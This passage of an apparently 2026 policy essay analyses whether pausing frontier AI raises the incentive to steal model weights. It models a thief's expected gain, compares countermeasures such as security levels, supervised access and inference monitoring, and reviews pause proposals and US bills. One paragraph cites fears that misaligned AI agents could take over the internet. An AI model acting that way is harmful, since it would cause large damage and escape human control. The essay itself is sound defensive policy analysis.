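| 40%, because the thief tries harder | 2.20v | 70% |

Whether real models become more useful to a thief that fast depends on what the thief wants. A state competing for the lead gains from the gap between the stolen model and its own, and that gap need not widen when both sides improve. Someone who wants to break into networks or build a weapon cares about what the model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models. The government tests of browser flaws suggest that a few months of progress can make far more than a 44% difference to such a thief.

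In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared an even steeper rise, writing that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei was worried about AI acting on its own, but someone who had stolen such a model could attempt the same thing on purpose.

Companies will train these stronger models when the pause ends, and thieves will then try to steal them, so the benefit lasts only if the companies have improved their security by then.

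### Does the case against pausing rest on theft?

Amodei's November essay gives three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and Amodei believes people can build it safely. The essay treats weight security as a reason for delay and does not include theft among its reasons against a pause.

Theft weakens the first of the three reasons, because a lead over China is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the leading model. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley explains Anthropic's refusal to stop alone as a bet. If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when a careful company moves quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Suppose, though, that a theft would hand the lead to a less careful rival and so reduce the 80%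 to 60%. If the chance of such a theft is 50%, carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, which halves its advantage over stopping. A company that says it must stay ahead therefore also has to show that it can protect its models from theft.

One argument against pausing does rest on theft, though Amodei does not make it. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead and stops for six months while its rival keeps training. Without a theft, the company is still three months ahead when it restarts. If the rival copies the weights on the first day and then advances at half the company's usual speed because it lacks chips, it ends the six months three months ahead. Had the company kept training, the same theft would have left the rival three months behind. A one-sided pause can therefore allow a rival that steals the weights to overtake the company instead of only narrowing its lead.

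A binding pause would keep a rival from building a successor to a stolen model, unless the rival cheats. Chip controls also help, by slowing that work. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger introduced earlier as thezvi, notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and partly relies on such measures to answer worries about China. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

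Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Until China agreed to stop, this pause would be one-sided, and a theft in those first months could damage it most.

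### Stopping before the dangerous model exists

The simplest argument for pausing early is that nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained. Barnett wants governments to be able to act before developers produce a catastrophically dangerous model. An early pause would still leave the weights of weaker models to steal. By the earlier formula, a stolen model is worth at most 10v, even under a permanent binding pause. If an early pause left only models worth a twentieth as much per year as the dangerous one, stealing one of them would be worth less than stealing the dangerous one in a race.

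It is hard to know when to stop development. Barnett accepts that nobody can predict which model will cross the danger threshold, or measure reliably whether one has, and concludes that governments should act too early rather than too late. They may already be late, because Barnett's threshold includes any model that substantially helps to build a dangerous one. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had been the main cause of faster progress since the summer. Some existing weights are probably also well worth stealing for an intelligence service, given the unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography.

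An early pause would still serve a purpose, because the next models would probably be even more dangerous than existing ones. But a pause starting now would have to include protection for weights that already exist.

Politics is the other obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. Inspections could also leak sensitive information. Barnett's immediate recommendations stop well short of a halt. They include keeping track of chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These steps would sacrifice little if a halt never came, but they would not prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime.

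### Waiting until security is good enough

Anthropic's delay follows a different rule, under which training waits until the protection is ready. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers pauses tied to safeguards over limits on computing power, because such pauses reward companies for making their technology safer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he would write the rule into law, so that the government would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

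The rule is sensible for weights, but competition limits how long a company can wait. Anthropic can wait alone for ordinary hardening, but probably not for SL5, which is unlikely to be available before 2028. A law covering every American company would remove the pressure from domestic rivals but not from Chinese ones. Someone would also have to decide how much security is enough. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but sees no way to avoid disputed judgements, because risk assessment is so immature.

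Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. However, the weights would already exist during the waiting period, so without strong security they could be stolen, and a thief would not follow the rule. Someone who stole the model on the first day could use it for AI research for up to 90 days before its owner was allowed to, which is equal to a third of a nine-month lead.

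It would also be a mistake to keep racing until security was ready for a pause. Preparing before a pause protects the weights better than preparing during it, but only if the preparation does not delay the start. For the thief in the table, suppose that nine months of work would cut the chance of success from 20% to 10%. If the company pauses and then does this work, the thief can expect to gain 1.05v. If it races for those nine months and then pauses, the thief can expect more than that if the new model is more than about 24% more valuable than the old one. Progress is probably faster than that for the most dangerous uses, so pausing first and improving security quickly would usually be better.

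### Open research, secret weights

Plan A would have companies publish their research while keeping their weights secret. This has some advantages against theft. Stolen models would go out of date as new ones arrived, and spies would have little reason to steal published techniques.

But openness also works against security. A thief who steals a closed model today may have to write the software to run it, whereas under Plan A much of the necessary code would be public. A thief could also use published techniques to make a stolen model stronger over time. Companies would be relying on the secrecy of the weights alone, since everything else would be available to covert projects. If this proved to be a mistake, companies could stop publishing but could not take back what people had already learned.

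The plan would also ban further advanced open-weight models, according to the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban. Dropping the ban would make theft less attractive, because free models would be less far behind the best closed ones. It would also give criminals most of what they might otherwise have to steal.

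The reviewer doubts that China would sign a deal. The reviewer estimates that the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, so Chinese leaders may not believe they need a deal to avoid being left behind. The author who replied conceded that this would undermine the argument that a deal is in China's interest, but thought it would give the United States more reason to want one. If China expected to catch up by itself, it would also have less reason to steal model weights.

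### Are free models good enough to make theft unimportant?

Someone could object that this gives theft too much weight. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, a thief gains about three months, so governments should decide whether to pause on other grounds.

In a race, the theft of a released model is largely unimportant because open-weight models soon match it. This does not hold for unreleased models, or during a pause that also stops open-weight development. A pause that let open-weight developers continue would keep theft unimportant, but it would also achieve little, since within months anyone could download a model as good as those its members had stopped improving. Theft therefore matters most under pauses that include open-weight developers, which are also the pauses most likely to work.

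### Which measures would make theft less attractive?

In the earlier calculation, a thief attempts the theft if p·V − C − E is above zero, where V depends on the yearly gain v and the useful life H. Each measure below changes at least one of these terms, but also has a drawback.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a set security level before the pause | Lowers p, raises C | Expensive facilities and slower work, or a later pause |
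| Keeping fewer copies | Lowers p | Fewer customers and less research |
| Supervised access for rivals | Lowers v | Rivals become more capable |
| Penalties for using stolen models | Raises E, lowers v | Disputes over proof, and retaliation |
| Monitoring of inference | Lowers v, raises E | Governments could read what people ask AI |

An earlier example shows how large the changes would have to be. In that example, a model was worth $433 million to a thief under a three-year binding pause. With a 20% chance of success and $60 million in costs and expected penalties, the thief could expect to gain about $27 million by trying to steal it.

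Better security would deter this thief if it reduced the chance of success below 14%. A state that valued the model at $5 billion would still try unless its chance of success fell below about 1%, so security has to stop the richest thieves rather than deter them.

Removing copies of the weights lowers the risk of theft most when there are many copies to remove. If each data centre with a copy had a 1% chance per year of having it stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 39% with 50 sites and 5% with five. But a company that served all its customers from five sites would have slower service and more serious outages, and might earn less money to spend on security.

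Supervised access would let a rival country use the best models on the owner's servers, with the owner or an inspector watching. If this replaced 31% of what the thief in the example would gain from a stolen copy, the attempt would no longer be worth making. It would have to replace 77% to bring a stolen model's value in a three-year pause back down to its value in a race. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining the agreement they propose. Supervised access would do little for a spy agency, which would not want the owner to see its questions, and the rival would have to trust that nobody would cut off its access.

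The Commerce Department's order in June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. A similar order during a pause would make a stolen copy more valuable to everyone it excluded.

How well a penalty deters theft depends on the chance of being caught. To deter the thief in the example, the expected penalty would have to rise by $27 million. If the victim discovers and proves one theft in ten, the actual penalty would have to be $270 million higher. A company with assets abroad might fear that, but a spy agency would not pay a fine. Other governments would have to punish the agency's state with trade or chip sanctions, which would also hurt their own exporters. Penalties for using a stolen model would also reach buyers who had no part in the theft and make resale harder.

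Monitoring inference could make a stolen model much less useful, but it has the most serious downside, a loss of privacy. According to the review of Plan A, governments would have physical access to the unencrypted text passing through nearly all AI chips. Only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, less than half a percent of the stock at the end of 2025, could serve consumers under a firm promise to keep no records. The reviewer compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer, and doubts that the promise would last. The author who replied said that Plan A could work with much more private use, and that most alternatives would bring worse surveillance.

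Checking only that chips run approved models would be less intrusive, because inspectors would not need to read anyone's questions, but they would have to make the check reliable. Barnett mentions a cruder fallback for cases where governments do not trust the monitoring, which is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they are off. That would keep a stolen model off those chips, but it would also deprive everyone else of AI.

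Deleting the weights would prevent their theft, if anyone could verify the deletion. Placing the only copies in international custody would give the world's intelligence services a single target.

None of the measures in the table shortens H. H would be shorter only if the pause were shorter or if the thief or open-weight developers kept making progress, and either would defeat part of the pause's purpose.

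### What do the treaty drafts and bills require?

Proposals for pausing cover chips in much more detail than existing weights. In their overview of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues list no security standard for weights, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls for better weight security. Barnett comes closest to a specific duty, proposing that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors keep watching its developer for attempts to take the weights out.

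Amodei's outline for legislation would require companies to assess security risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. During a halt, no new training would begin, so this requirement would not make companies reassess the models they already had.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. A House draft bill from June would require studies of weight security, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would also let companies continue to share information about cyber threats without antitrust worries until 2035, which could help one company warn the others about an intruder.

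Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the July version counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm. This rule is broader than Anthropic's June proposal, which covered the removal of weights, and it could reveal an intruder who had not yet copied them. It would still mainly require developers to report a failure.

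*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which gives the regulator less power over models that a company doesn't release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a standard for weight security in any of the bills.

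The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Evaluators might notice poorly protected weights, though each evaluator would also be another insider to vet. The bill would also require models to meet government safety standards, which could include security for their weights. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. During those 18 months, the government could stop a company from training new models, but it would probably have no federal security standard to apply to the company's existing ones. Lawmakers could close that gap by making every halting order require a list of all copies of the weights, a minimum level of protection for each, and a deadline for reaching it.
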